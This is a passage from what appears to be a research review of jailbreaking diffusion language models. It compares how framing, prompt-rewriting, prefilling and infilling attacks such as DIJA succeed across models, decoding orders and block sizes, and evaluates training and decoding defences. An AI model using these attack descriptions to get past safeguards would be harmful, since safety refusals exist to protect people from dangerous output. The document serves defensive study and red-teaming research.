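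They then tested framing without rewording. This attack needs access only to the prompt and uses no gradients, second model or repeated attempts. The table shows success rates according to the model judges.

| Requests and model | Plain request | ReNeLLM | Framing alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JailbreakBench, LLaDA chat | 15% | 63% | 86% |
| JailbreakBench, LLaDA 1.5 | 10% | 64% | 87% |
| JailbreakBench, Dream chat | 0% | 11% | 33% |
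| HarmBench, LLaDA chat | 22% | 44% | 78% |
| HarmBench, LLaDA 1.5 | 20% | 46% | 79% |
| HarmBench, Dream chat | 1% | 6% | 14% |

Framing alone beat ReNeLLM in every row, perhaps because rewording sometimes changes a request's meaning. On LLaDA, framing also beat DIJA, even though DIJA requires control over the response area. Dream was much more resistant to framing, but DIJA still succeeded on 58% of HarmBench requests to it by fixing text in its response.

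He and colleagues use their distance measure to explain why framing attacks succeed. On LLaDA 1.5, the estimated distance stayed high throughout denoising under ReNeLLM, and the product of the shrinkage factors stayed close to 1 for both framing attacks. But they estimated each factor by dividing one step's distance by the previous step's, so the product is just the final distance divided by the initial one. A product near 1 therefore means only that refusal phrases were about as rare at the end as at the beginning, which restates the result.

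The measure also does not track attack success across models. On LLaDA's chat version, the distance did fall under ReNeLLM, but the attack succeeded almost exactly as often as on LLaDA 1.5.

A simpler explanation is that a harmless-looking task can weaken the model's tendency to refuse, which is visible before it commits any tokens. A refusal would also be out of place in the kind of text the task calls for. If the tendency to refuse is weak from the start, no harmful fragment has to survive denoising. The same method would work on autoregressive models too, and ReNeLLM was developed for them.

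The framing approach also worked on Gemini Diffusion, a closed model. He and colleagues entered ten JailbreakBench requests by hand, since the model had no public programming interface, and got unsafe output for five. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. They give no rate for the same requests without the framing, so the test doesn't show how much the framing raised the success rate.

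### Why reported success rates differ

Studies of the same attack on the same model often report very different success rates. The table lists results for LLaDA's chat version, all scored by model judges. A dash means the study gives no figure.

| Requests and study | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | ReNeLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench, Zhang and colleagues | 6% | 2% | 0% | – |
| JailbreakBench, Wen and colleagues | 0% | 12% | 29% | 80% |
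| JailbreakBench, He and colleagues | 15% | – | 18% | 63% |
| JailbreakBench, Gan and colleagues | 11% | 27% | 14% | 78% |
| HarmBench, Wen and colleagues | 17.7% | 24.3% | 43.6% | 34.2% |
| HarmBench, He and colleagues | 22% | – | 33% | 44% |

PAIR's rate ranges from 0% to 43.6%. The table omits Gan and colleagues' HarmBench figures for these attacks because they match Wen and colleagues' figures to the decimal and so don't count as a separate measurement.

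The choice of requests affects attacks differently. In the two studies that used both HarmBench and JailbreakBench, PAIR did better on HarmBench and ReNeLLM did better on JailbreakBench, although the judges also differed between the benchmarks. A single adjustment for benchmark difficulty therefore could not make the results comparable.

The three teams used different judges on JailbreakBench, and the choice of judge can greatly change the reported success rate. For ReNeLLM on Dream, He and colleagues report 11% with GPT-4o, and Wen and colleagues report 11.5% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but Gan and colleagues report 74% with Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier. Wen's and Gan's teams report the same average harm score, 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the responses may have been similar, with Llama Guard 4 more likely to label them unsafe.

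On HarmBench, both teams judged responses with a fine-tuned Llama classifier, so response length may matter more than the judge. Wen and colleagues let the model write 512 tokens, and He and colleagues 128. Longer responses can make harmful answers more likely, which may explain why PAIR did better in Wen and colleagues' study, but ReNeLLM did worse there. Both teams used 32 denoising steps, so the model filled in 16 tokens per step in the longer responses instead of four, and filling in so many at once can make text less coherent. PAIR and ReNeLLM also generate new prompts on every run, which adds variation unrelated to the judge or response length.

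These differences affect the claim that diffusion models resist prompt attacks better than autoregressive models. Attacks succeeded less often on all three diffusion models tested by He and colleagues than on GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues compared four diffusion models with two autoregressive ones and judged them similarly resistant. Diffusion models also differ greatly from one another. In the same HarmBench test, PAIR succeeded on 43.6% of requests to LLaDA's chat version and 1.5% of those to Dream.

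Xie and colleagues report the largest exception. They tried eight prompt attacks on LLaDA's unmodified chat version, and each succeeded on between 57% and 80% of requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. One of them, TAP, is closely related to PAIR and reached 79% on HarmBench. Their two judges gave broadly similar rates, so a single lenient judge probably didn't cause the high results. The gap could come from the attacks, which differ from those in the table, or from the number of attempts per request, but neither has been shown to explain it.

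## How much depends on generation order and how much on training

The best evidence on generation order comes from comparisons within one study, because judges, requests and response lengths differ so much between studies. An autoregressive model and a diffusion model usually differ in at least the order in which they commit tokens, the task they were trained on, and their training data, including the safety data. Decoding one set of weights in several orders changes only the order, whereas comparing Llama with LLaDA changes all three.

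### One model in five decoding orders

Jeung and colleagues ran three attacks on three diffusion models, using five generation orders. PAIR and ReNeLLM rewrite the prompt, while DIJA places fixed text in the response. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests.

| Model and attack | Left to right | Right to left | Most confident first | Lowest entropy first | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
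| LLaDA chat, PAIR | 71.3% | 76.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| LLaDA chat, ReNeLLM | 51.9% | 54.4% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 58.1% |
| LLaDA chat, DIJA | 81.3% | 79.4% | 83.1% | 84.4% | 76.9% |
| LLaDA 1.5, PAIR | 72.5% | 74.4% | 70.0% | 75.6% | 75.0% |
| LLaDA 1.5, ReNeLLM | 54.4% | 50.0% | 57.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |
| LLaDA 1.5, DIJA | 78.8% | 80.6% | 83.8% | 81.9% | 84.4% |
| Dream chat, PAIR | 19.4% | 0.6% | 11.3% | 18.8% | 11.3% |
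| Dream chat, ReNeLLM | 49.4% | 0.0% | 40.6% | 50.0% | 11.9% |
| Dream chat, DIJA | 87.5% | 85.0% | 84.4% | 80.6% | 83.1% |

On LLaDA's chat version, DIJA succeeded on 76.9% to 84.4% of requests, depending on the order. The rounded figures suggest that the test used 160 requests. Five independent samples of that size, all with a true rate of 80%, would typically show a difference of about seven points between the highest and the lowest, so order may have no effect here. DIJA fixes its text before the first step, and every gap has some of that text next to it, so it probably matters little which gap the decoder fills first.

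PAIR and ReNeLLM leave the whole response open, so generation order could matter more, but their success rates also varied by less than eight points on both LLaDA models. The PAIR rates are far above the 33% to 43.6% that other teams measured on HarmBench, so only the differences within the table are informative.

LLaDA is therefore about equally easy to attack whether it writes from left to right or in any other order. Even when it decodes from left to right, it differs from an autoregressive model because its network still attends to the masks and any fixed text further along, and its weights still come from masked training. The test can't show what two-way attention or masked training contributes.

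Jeung and colleagues found that Dream mostly produces end-of-sequence tokens when it decodes from right to left, which makes it seem almost immune to the prompt attacks. Their responses had 512 positions, and the last one usually lies beyond the end of an answer, where an end-of-sequence token is likely. Once the decoder commits one there, another becomes likely one place to the left, and this can continue until the response is empty. Jeung and colleagues suggest that Dream does this because it started from the weights of Qwen2.5, which are biased towards writing forwards. LLaDA also learned to predict end-of-sequence padding, but its rates did not collapse, which supports that explanation. Under DIJA, the fixed text rules out an empty response, and Dream's rate from right to left was 85.0%.

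An attack success rate can be low because the model is safe or because it is broken. A broken model may explain why ReNeLLM's success rate on Dream was only 11.9% when the text was generated in random order.

### Order matters more once text is fixed

*TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four diffusion models in six generation orders, with and without text fixed around the response. The models wrote 256 tokens, one per step, in blocks of 64. The table shows the share of 50 AdvBench requests that led to an answer GPT-4o judged harmful when the fixed texts were short. It leaves out the sixth order, a variant of the confidence rule with mostly similar results.

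| Model and fixed text | Left to right | Right to left | Most confident first | Lowest entropy first | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA chat, none | 4% | 0% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| LLaDA chat, after the response | 66% | 82% | 72% | 80% | 76% |
| LLaDA chat, before and after | 96% | 88% | 90% | 92% | 86% |
| Dream chat, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dream chat, after the response | 14% | 36% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
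| Dream chat, before and after | 98% | 52% | 50% | 76% | 32% |

Without fixed text, neither model gave harmful answers to more than 4% of requests in any order. Some of the other responses may have been incoherent rather than safe, but another measurement suggests that plain refusals don't depend on order. Bach and colleagues measured the ratio of refusal to compliance tokens in the fully masked response. It was higher for a random harmful request than for a random harmless one 86% of the time in LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5, and 90% of the time in Dream. The decoder had not yet committed any tokens, so its order can't have affected this result.

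With text fixed before and after the response, Dream's rate ranged from 32% in random order to 98% from left to right. The 98% is probably due to Dream's origins in Qwen2.5. From left to right, Dream continues directly from the agreeable opening, as Qwen2.5 would, while in other orders it can commit tokens elsewhere first. Mo and colleagues attribute the low rates in random order to poorer text, so part of the range reflects differences in text quality rather than in how readily Dream refuses.

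When text was fixed only after the response, right to left was the most harmful order for both models. Mo and colleagues suggest that this is because decoding then starts next to the fixed text, which influences it more directly. However, the order was probably reversed only within each block, while the blocks themselves ran left to right. Changing the block length noticeably shifted LLaDA's right-to-left results but hardly affected its left-to-right ones, which fits that reading. The first tokens committed would then be near position 64, almost 200 tokens before the fixed text, so closeness couldn't be the whole explanation. Reversal only within blocks would also explain why right-to-left decoding stopped Dream from responding in Jeung and colleagues' prompt attacks but not in Mo and colleagues' experiments.

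Mo and colleagues also tested privacy. The models acted as database managers and received 500 requests for personal information that they should have withheld. Without any fixed text, the average leakage rate over the four models was 51.2% from left to right, 53.8% in random order and 42.0% with the confidence rule. According to them, the confidence rule leaked less because refusal tokens often have high confidence early on, so the rule commits them before the private details and the decoder can't take them back. Right to left had the lowest rate, 23.0%, but again because the text was poor.

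Generation order thus had more effect on privacy requests, where the models were close to evenly divided between refusing and complying, than on plainly harmful ones. The order determines which tokens are committed first, and those tokens can decide the outcome when it is in doubt, but if training has made a refusal almost certain, the model refuses in any order.

Results often differed more between models than between generation orders. With short text fixed after the response, the average rate over all orders was 73% for LLaDA and 9% for LLaDA-MoE, a related model that uses only part of its network for each token. The two models differ in both training and network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

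Jeung and colleagues' results include a cleaner test of training, because the architecture and decoding rule stayed the same. Fine-tuning LLaDA's chat version on only the safe examples in BeaverTails raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 14.6% to 44.0%, and the same fine-tuning raised Dream's rate from 0.2% to 31.5%. The researchers' own safety training lowered DIJA's success rate on LLaDA from 82.9% to 1.3%. Every change to LLaDA's generation order had a much smaller effect.

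Infilling attacks can also work on a hosted commercial model, Inception Labs' Mercury Edit 2, which accepts text with gaps through its interface. In Mo and colleagues' test, it gave no harmful answers to plain requests, but with longer text fixed before and after the response, it answered 70% of AdvBench requests and 74% of JailbreakBench requests harmfully.

### Sampling as a separate factor

Besides the order of generation, a sampling procedure determines how many tokens the model commits at once, whether it can revise them, and how it chooses among candidates. In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) compared refusals under autoregressive and diffusion sampling. They conclude that the choice between the two plays a central role in safety, distinct from that of the model's learned representations.

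A signal called SRI (step-wise refusal internal dynamics) follows a refusal during generation by tracking the model's activations at each step. Harmful responses showed what the paper calls incomplete internal recovery, in which the activations moved partly back towards refusal but no refusal appeared in the text. A text-based measure would miss this. Wang and colleagues saw a similar case, in which refusal words were predicted but never committed, although those words are visible in the model's predictions.

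To separate the effects of sampling from those of learned representations, an experiment has to run the same weights with different samplers, because two separately trained models differ in both. Experiments that did this had mixed results. Changing the generation order made almost no difference to LLaDA's response to DIJA but changed Dream's rate by 66 points when text was fixed before and after the response. In the earlier tests of jailbreak prompts and PAD, committing tokens at random or eight at a time lowered attack success by at most ten points.

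These results fit a weaker version of Rahimi and colleagues' conclusion. Sampling can determine whether a model trained to refuse actually does so, but how much it matters depends on the model and the attack. The strongest effects also come with changes in text quality, so tests need to check whether the model still answers harmless questions properly under each sampler.

### Three Gemma models with the same opening

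The hackathon participants who tested insertions in DiffusionGemma also compared it with two autoregressive models, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4. They gave all three the same 60 StrongREJECT requests with a prefilled opening that the models could not change, and had GPT-4.1 score the responses. Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma were vulnerable and had similar average harm scores. Gemma 2, the oldest of the three, was the least vulnerable.

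Because DiffusionGemma is a fine-tuned Gemma 4, their similar scores suggest that the switch to diffusion neither removed the weakness to prefilling nor made it much worse. But the conversion changed both the weights and the way the model generates text, and the effects of these two changes could have cancelled out.

Neither Gemma 2 nor Gemma 4 uses diffusion, so diffusion can't explain the difference between them. The participants attribute it to safety training, but the two generations also differ in their other training data and architecture. The comparison shows that two autoregressive models can differ more under the same attack than an autoregressive model and its diffusion descendant do.

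Gemma 2's result also does not show that its refusals hold up throughout a response, because a model can recover from a short agreeable phrase and still continue a long harmful text. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the smaller Gemma 2 9B almost never refused after the long prefills. The comparison between Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma used only 60 requests and one run per condition, so it would also have missed small differences.

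Prefilling is the only attack that allows this kind of direct comparison, because in an autoregressive model, text fixed later in a response can't affect its beginning.

### Why the two kinds of model are hard to separate

Xie and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between generation step and token position in LLaDA, which suggests that diffusion models often work roughly from left to right in practice. If a model commits four tokens per step in a 128-token response, strict left-to-right order would raise the average position of new tokens from 2.5 at the first step to 126.5 at the last, while random order would keep it around 64.5.

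An average like this doesn't show the order within a short stretch of text. Suppose the decoder uses four blocks of 32 tokens and fills each block in random order. The average position would be about 16.5 for the first eight steps, then 48.5, 80.5 and 112.5 for the later blocks. These averages follow the same upward path even though the order within each block is random. A refusal fits inside one block, so the near-linear curve is little evidence of the order in which the model commits the words of a refusal.

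If confident predictions usually come at the left, decoding by confidence generates text in a similar order to decoding from left to right, so similar results from the two are weak evidence that order is unimportant. Right-to-left and random order are stronger tests, but they are further from how the model normally writes.

#### Inherited weights

Dream was built from Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, so it did not learn to refuse from scratch. Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, found that diffusion models built from Qwen2.5 keep much of the small set of neurons on which Qwen2.5's refusals depend. Similarities between how Dream and autoregressive models refuse may therefore come from inherited weights, so they can't show that diffusion training by itself leads to the same kind of refusal.

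LLaDA is more useful for that question because its developers trained it from scratch rather than starting from an autoregressive model's weights. Its safety training also mainly affected the earliest denoising steps, so this pattern doesn't require inherited weights. It may still require the same kind of training data.

#### Refusals written in the same form

Developers train left-to-right and diffusion models on similar refusals, which begin with a stock opening and include no examples of a model starting to comply and then refusing. A diffusion model trained on this data learns to put the refusal at the start of the text, even though its decoder could begin anywhere.

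Xie and colleagues trained LLaDA to favour refusal sentences between the 20th and 60th tokens, and it then produced them there. The usual position of a refusal therefore comes at least partly from training.

#### The effect of blocks on refusals

Block decoding, which *AdaBlock-dLLM* (2025) calls semi-autoregressive, makes a diffusion model generate text almost like an autoregressive one when the blocks are very short. If the freedom to generate tokens in any order has a large effect on refusals, block length should affect them too.

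Mo and colleagues varied LLaDA's block size from 16 to 128 tokens. The table gives averages over all six orders for the 50 AdvBench requests, again with short fixed texts.

| Fixed text | Blocks of 16 | Blocks of 32 | Blocks of 64 | Blocks of 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| After the response | 72% | 72% | 73% | 75% |
| Before and after | 91% | 88% | 90% | 87% |

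The left-to-right results give an estimate of the noise. With one token per step, the order is the same for every block length, so these results should not change, but they varied by up to four points, or two requests out of 50. The averages in the table vary by no more than that.

The averages hide a clear effect of block size in random order. The rate with text before and after the response fell from 96% with blocks of 16 tokens to 76% with blocks of 128, and on JailbreakBench it fell from 89% to 72%. Longer blocks let a random order depart further from left to right, which probably makes the text less coherent. The lower rate is therefore more likely to reflect poor writing than better refusals.

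There are also reasons to expect shorter blocks in this range to have little effect on refusals. A stock refusal often fits within the first 16 or 32 tokens, so the decoder can fill it in any order even with the shorter blocks. LLaDA's network also takes in text fixed in later blocks as input, so that text can still influence the opening when blocks are shorter.

Other models build the restriction into the network. *AdaBlock-dLLM* notes that the original version of block decoding used an attention mask that stops each block from attending to later ones. With this mask, text fixed in a later block can't influence an earlier refusal. Two models with the same block length can therefore respond differently to the same insertion, so a study should report the attention pattern along with the block length.

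Response length affected how often LLaDA refused plain requests more than generation order or block length did. Mo and colleagues found that it gave harmful answers to about 1% of plain requests at 128 or 256 tokens and about 14% at 1,024. An experiment on generation order should therefore keep response length fixed as well.

### The missing experiment

DiffusionGemma allows a partial test because its weights can also generate text from left to right. Researchers could give the same prefilled requests to Gemma 4, to DiffusionGemma in left-to-right mode, and to DiffusionGemma in diffusion mode. A difference between the first two would come from the conversion, which changed the weights. A difference between the last two would come from how the model generates text. The test would need several hundred requests and a check of answer quality in each mode.

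That experiment would still start with a model that had learned to refuse through left-to-right training. To find out how generation order affects safety training, researchers would need to train an autoregressive model and a diffusion model from scratch on the same text, and then on the same safety data.

*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides a template for the first stage. It compares one small model of each kind, trained with the same data, number of steps, batch size, model dimensions and hardware. The diffusion model took 113.0 minutes to train and the autoregressive one 107.9, so the extra training time is not a great obstacle. Among 1,000 generated texts, 93.4% of the diffusion model's openings were unique, compared with 3.3% of the autoregressive model's. The generation method evidently can affect how uniform openings are even with identical data, which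 matters for refusals that depend on a stock opening. But these models had no safety training, and a model that trains in two hours is too small to give meaningful answers to harmful requests.

A larger pair of models, one left-to-right and one diffusion, could each be trained in two versions, making four models in all. One version would learn from ordinary refusals only, and the other would also see examples of recovery from harmful text. If the training data are the main cause of shallow refusals, the recovery examples should help both kinds of model by a similar amount. The two kinds should still differ after identical safety training if the generation method matters independently. The tests would have to begin every response with harmful text of the same length, and the diffusion models would also need tests with harmful text at later positions.

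Even then, "the same training" would be hard to define. In the small-scale comparison, the autoregressive model learned faster and began to overfit earlier, while the diffusion model improved slowly but steadily. After the same number of steps, one model could have learned its refusals more thoroughly than the other for reasons unrelated to generation order. Researchers would have to compare the models at several points in training, ideally where both refuse plain harmful requests equally often.

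## Training and decoding defences for diffusion language models

Ordinary safety training teaches a diffusion model to refuse when the response is still empty, but gives it almost no practice at refusing once part of a harmful answer is in place. To fix this, some researchers retrain the model, either on training examples that contain harmful text or on refusals that come later in the response. Others change which tokens the decoder commits, without changing the weights.

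### An end-of-sequence token in every gap

A2D (any-order, any-step defence) changes only the target that the model learns to predict. For a prompt x, a response y and its masked copy ỹ, Jeung and colleagues minimise

Loss(θ) = −E [ (1/λ) · Σ_i 1(ỹ_i = mask) · log p_θ(z_i | x, ỹ) ]

This is the ordinary masked diffusion loss with z_i in place of the original token y_i. The target z_i is y_i in harmless responses and the end-of-sequence token in harmful ones, so the model learns to fill every masked position in a harmful response with end-of-sequence tokens. The harmless responses include safe answers to harmful requests, so training also preserves the model's ability to refuse in words.

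Random masking makes this work for any order and any step. If λ is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that one particular set of m positions out of L stays visible, with all the others masked, is

∫₀¹ (1 − λ)^m · λ^(L−m) dλ = 1 / [ (L + 1) · C(L, m) ]

where C(L, m) is the number of sets of that size. Every number of visible tokens from 0 to L is therefore equally likely, and so is every arrangement of a given number. A decoding order is just a path through these arrangements, so no order leads to a kind of row that training leaves out. The model still has to generalise a great deal, because the training set contained only 1,733 harmful responses and 1,288 harmless ones, repeated for ten epochs.

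The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests for LLaDA's chat version. Refusal training teaches the model to answer harmful requests with a complete refusal. Preference training teaches it to favour the safe answer in pairs of safe and harmful answers.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | Preference training | A2D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 14.6% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
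| PAIR | 77.5% | 65.4% | 32.3% | 12.3% |
| ReNeLLM | 56.5% | 41.7% | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Prefilling | 69.6% | 65.8% | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| DIJA | 82.9% | 79.6% | 45.0% | 1.3% |

Refusal training, which never shows the model a harmful answer, left DIJA almost as effective as before. Preference training, which shows harmful answers as ones to avoid, roughly halved DIJA's success rate. Only A2D trains the model on what to do when harmful text surrounds a gap. The KL divergence from the base model fits this explanation. In LLaDA 1.5 it normally drops sharply after the first few steps, but with A2D it stayed high throughout the response.

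The two prompt attacks, PAIR and ReNeLLM, kept more of their effectiveness. Both disguise the request, and the response may also look harmless at first, so the model has less evidence of harm. Against LLaDA 1.5, ReNeLLM still succeeded on 22.1% of requests.

Generation order also affects PAIR more after A2D than before. PAIR's success rate on the retrained LLaDA was 8.8% with right-to-left decoding and 22.5% with left-to-right, whereas its rates on the original model were all between 71% and 77%. Right-to-left decoding starts where end-of-sequence tokens are most likely anyway, which may help the refusal spread. DIJA's success rate stayed below 4% in all five orders on all three models.

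#### A single missing sentence

Jeung and colleagues also built a seemingly harder test, in which the attacker supplies a harmful response with one sentence missing. A2D reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero on LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 and to zero on Dream. The attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on every other version of Dream.

This case contains an extreme amount of harmful text, which makes the harm easy to recognise. Training covers it directly, since rows with very few gaps are as common as rows with very many. PAIR is arguably the harder test, even though the attacker controls much less.

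#### What A2D costs

LLaDA lost little general ability. Its average score fell from 66.6 to 66.2 on general knowledge and reasoning and from 41.4 to 40.6 on mathematics and science questions, and rose from 32.6 to 35.0 on programming. A training step takes as much computation as a step of ordinary fine-tuning and about a third as much as a step of the preference training.

Using the end-of-sequence token as the target does more to preserve the model's abilities than to make it safer. When the target was a rare word, a common word or an unused symbol instead, DIJA's success rate was still between 1.9% and 3.1%, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 3 to 8 points lower. LLaDA already produces long runs of end-of-sequence tokens as padding, so the new behaviour disrupts it less.

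The retrained models refused none of the XSTest prompts, which sound harmful but are not. The result was less clear for longer prompts. Jeung and colleagues measured how often each model complied with the 70 longest prompts in OR-Bench, another collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | LLaDA chat | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 55.7% | 45.7% | 14.3% |
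| Refusal training | 25.7% | 28.6% | 4.3% |
| Preference training | 44.3% | 20.0% | 12.9% |
| A2D | 47.1% | 54.3% | 12.9% |

LLaDA's compliance fell by 8.6 percentage points and LLaDA 1.5's rose by the same amount. Each change amounts to six prompts, so neither is firm evidence. The test suggests that A2D causes fewer unnecessary refusals than refusal training, but it is too small to rule out a drop in compliance on long, sensitive requests such as a detailed medical question.

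A wrongly refused user may also not learn why, because an end-of-sequence token leaves the response empty or cut short, whereas an ordinary refusal apologises and perhaps suggests an alternative. The same training also has a separate use during generation, when the token's probability can serve as a warning signal.

#### The same idea in autoregressive models

A small trial suggests that A2D doesn't depend on diffusion. Jeung and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to produce an end-of-sequence token after a harmful beginning. This reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 47.5% on Qwen2.5 and 46.3% on Llama to zero on both. PAIR's success rate barely changed on Qwen2.5 (11.9% to 11.3%) but fell from 42.5% to 29.4% on Llama.

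Qi and colleagues' recovery training worked in much the same way, except that it trained the model to write a refusal where A2D trains it to output an end-of-sequence token. In both autoregressive and diffusion models, training on responses that already contain harmful text sharply reduces the success of attacks that insert such text. Because the models generate text in different orders, the training examples need harmful text at the beginning of the response for an autoregressive model, but in any arrangement for a diffusion model.

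### Rewarding refusals in the middle

Xie and colleagues took a different approach, based on their view that the middle of a response matters most and is hard for an attacker to reach through the prompt. Their method, MOSA (middle-token safety alignment), rewards LLaDA for making a refusal likely somewhere between the 20th and the 60th token. For a sentence s with n tokens, they try each possible starting position k in that window and keep the best score:

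score(s) = max_k Σ_{j=1}^{n} log p_θ(s_j at position k + j − 1)

The reward compares a randomly chosen refusal with a randomly chosen harmful continuation:

R = score(s_safe) − score(s_harmful)

The reward settled at 15 to 18 during training. At a reward of 15, the refusal at its best position is e^15, or about 3 million, times as likely as the harmful sentence at its own best position. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model limits other changes. Each refusal also contains a token that ends the response, so a model that begins a harmful response should stop soon afterwards.

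Training used 3,000 harmful requests and took about 12 minutes on two graphics processors. For comparison, Xie and colleagues trained a second model in the same way but with the reward on the initial tokens. The attack success rate, averaged over eight prompt attacks on AdvBench, was about 73% for the original model, 30% for the second model and 7% for MOSA. The results on HarmBench were similar. The most successful attacks against MOSA hid the request in a story or spread it over several exchanges, succeeding 8% to 15% of the time.

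This comparison supports the method better than the theory behind it. LLaDA already puts its refusals at the start, so extra training there strengthens an existing defence. MOSA adds a second refusal in the middle, so an attack has to overcome both. Experiments with identical wording at every position suggest that the start has more influence, but the middle could still be a good place for a second refusal.

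MOSA lowered LLaDA's accuracy on mathematics problems from 69.8% to 68.3%, on MMLU from 66.4% to 65.9% and on programming from 32.8% to 30.4%. None of these tests includes harmless requests that sound harmful, so they can't measure over-refusal.

### Training on contaminated rows

Yamabe and Sakuma adapted recovery training more directly, in a method they call recovery alignment. They start with a harmful request x and a harmful answer h, leave t randomly chosen tokens of h in the row, mask the rest and let the model finish. A separate reward model scores the final response for safety and usefulness, and reinforcement learning maximises

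E [ R(x, ŷ) ], where ŷ is the response that the model completes from t tokens of h

The number t grows during training. At step s of S it is

t = ⌊ t_min + (s/S) · (t_max − t_min) ⌋

so the model practises on rows with little harmful text before it meets rows with a lot. Keeping t constant worked poorly. If the constant is small, the model never meets the hard cases, and if it is large, the model rarely finds a safe response to learn from. Drawing t at random was better but still not as good as raising it steadily. With too high a maximum, the model learned to earn its reward with meaningless text.

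Target responses for recovery training are easier to write for autoregressive models, because a stock refusal can follow any harmful opening, even if the change is abrupt. In a diffusion model, harmful tokens may be scattered across the response and would interrupt a stock refusal, so someone would need to write a safe response that fits around each set of fixed words. Yamabe and Sakuma point to the cost of making such data. A reward model avoids that cost because it only has to score what the diffusion model writes. This makes RECAP, which rewards reasoning models for abandoning unsafe reasoning supplied to them, a closer autoregressive counterpart than recovery training.

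The table gives results for LLaDA's chat version on JailbreakBench. The third column is for the same reinforcement learning from fully masked rows, without any harmful tokens. The last column is an independent test of MOSA.

| Attack | Original | Reward only, empty rows | Recovery alignment | MOSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One random harmful-answer token | 17.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| About 16 tokens | 88.7% | 76.7% | 8.3% | 79.7% |
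| About 32 tokens | 96.7% | 92.3% | 50.7% | 94.7% |
| PAD | 67.3% | 40.7% | 1.0% | 32.3% |
| DIJA | 92.0% | 82.3% | 35.7% | 86.7% |
| PAIR | 44.3% | 26.3% | 10.0% | 27.3% |
| ReNeLLM | 92.7% | 75.7% | 72.3% | 77.7% |
| Crescendo | 81.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% | 66.3% |

The third and fourth columns use the same reward model and learning method, so comparing them shows the effect of the contaminated rows. PAD fell from 40.7% to 1.0% and DIJA from 82.3% to 35.7%. PAIR and Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several messages, also fell considerably, although neither puts text in the response. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that any successful attack has to produce harmful tokens at some step, which gives the model another chance to detect the harm. ReNeLLM hardly changed, perhaps because its harmless framing also disguises the harm in the response.

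With 32 consecutive harmful tokens, the attack still succeeded about half the time. There may be no coherent safe response that includes that many fixed tokens, so some of these successes may not be failures of the model. MMaDA-MixCoT, which started with little safety training, remained much weaker, with a DIJA attack success rate of 70.0%.

A2D looks stronger against DIJA than recovery alignment does. On the same set of requests, Jeung and colleagues report that A2D reduces the attack's success rate from 87.5% to 1.3%. The judges and attack set-ups differ, but A2D could also plausibly be stronger because the model only has to stop, while a model trained with recovery alignment has to write something sensible around the attacker's text.

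Recovery alignment left LLaDA's average over eleven tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming almost unchanged (52.2% against 52.6%). Scores on individual tests changed more, falling from 22.0% to 17.1% on one programming test and rising from 47.6% to 53.4% on a test of truthfulness. Like the tests used for MOSA, these do not measure unnecessary refusals.

MOSA performed much worse in this independent test than in its own paper. DIJA still succeeded on 86.7% of requests, though Xie and colleagues didn't design MOSA for this kind of attack, since they assumed an attacker who controls only the prompt. PAIR, ReNeLLM and Crescendo are prompt attacks, and they succeeded on 27% to 78% of requests. The two tests used different attacks and requests, so their results don't contradict each other, but MOSA evidently doesn't protect against all prompt attacks.

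### Committing a refusal before it fades

A decoding defence needs no training, and a company can switch it on for an existing model. While generating an unsafe response, a model often predicts refusal words for a few steps and then drops them. RAEC (refusal-aware early commitment), by Wang and colleagues, makes the decoder commit such a word before the model drops it.

RAEC considers only the first eight denoising steps and the first eight positions. At each masked position, it adds up the probabilities of the refusal tokens to get m_ref and those of ten compliance tokens, such as "Sure" and "Step", to get m_comp. It looks for

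m_ref ≥ τ and m_ref ≥ m_comp + 0.001

and also requires a refusal token among the ten most likely tokens at that position. If all this holds for three steps in a row, the decoder commits the most likely refusal token there. It does so at most twice per response.

The threshold τ, taken from the persistence measurements, is very low (0.6% for LLaDA and 0.2% for Dream). The rule can therefore commit a word with a low probability, as long as the compliance words are even less likely. In the earlier invented example, the probability of "sorry" fell to 0.20, which would still be a strong signal under RAEC.

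| Requests | LLaDA chat, normal | LLaDA chat, RAEC | Dream chat, normal | Dream chat, RAEC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrongREJECT | 1.28% | 1.60% | 1.92% | 0.00% |
| StrongREJECT with DIJA | 8.63% | 6.71% | 3.83% | 0.96% |
| JailbreakBench | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.00% | 0.00% |
| JailbreakBench with DIJA | 8.00% | 6.00% | 5.00% | 3.00% |
| HarmBench | 28.75% | 23.25% | 10.00% | 5.25% |
| HarmBench with DIJA | 40.50% | 34.00% | 26.50% | 12.75% |

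Most of these reductions are small, and several start from rates that were already low. On JailbreakBench with DIJA, LLaDA improves by two requests out of 100. Two human evaluators judged the same responses and found larger reductions, from 14% to 7% and from 12% to 8%. In a separate test with PAIR, LLaDA's rate fell from 48% to 36%.

The DIJA figures are also hard to compare with those of other teams, who report that DIJA succeeds on more than 80% of JailbreakBench requests to this model, ten times the rate here before any defence. RAEC's effect on the attack at full strength is therefore unknown. It probably helps little if the attacker has filled the first eight positions, because it can act only on positions that are still masked.

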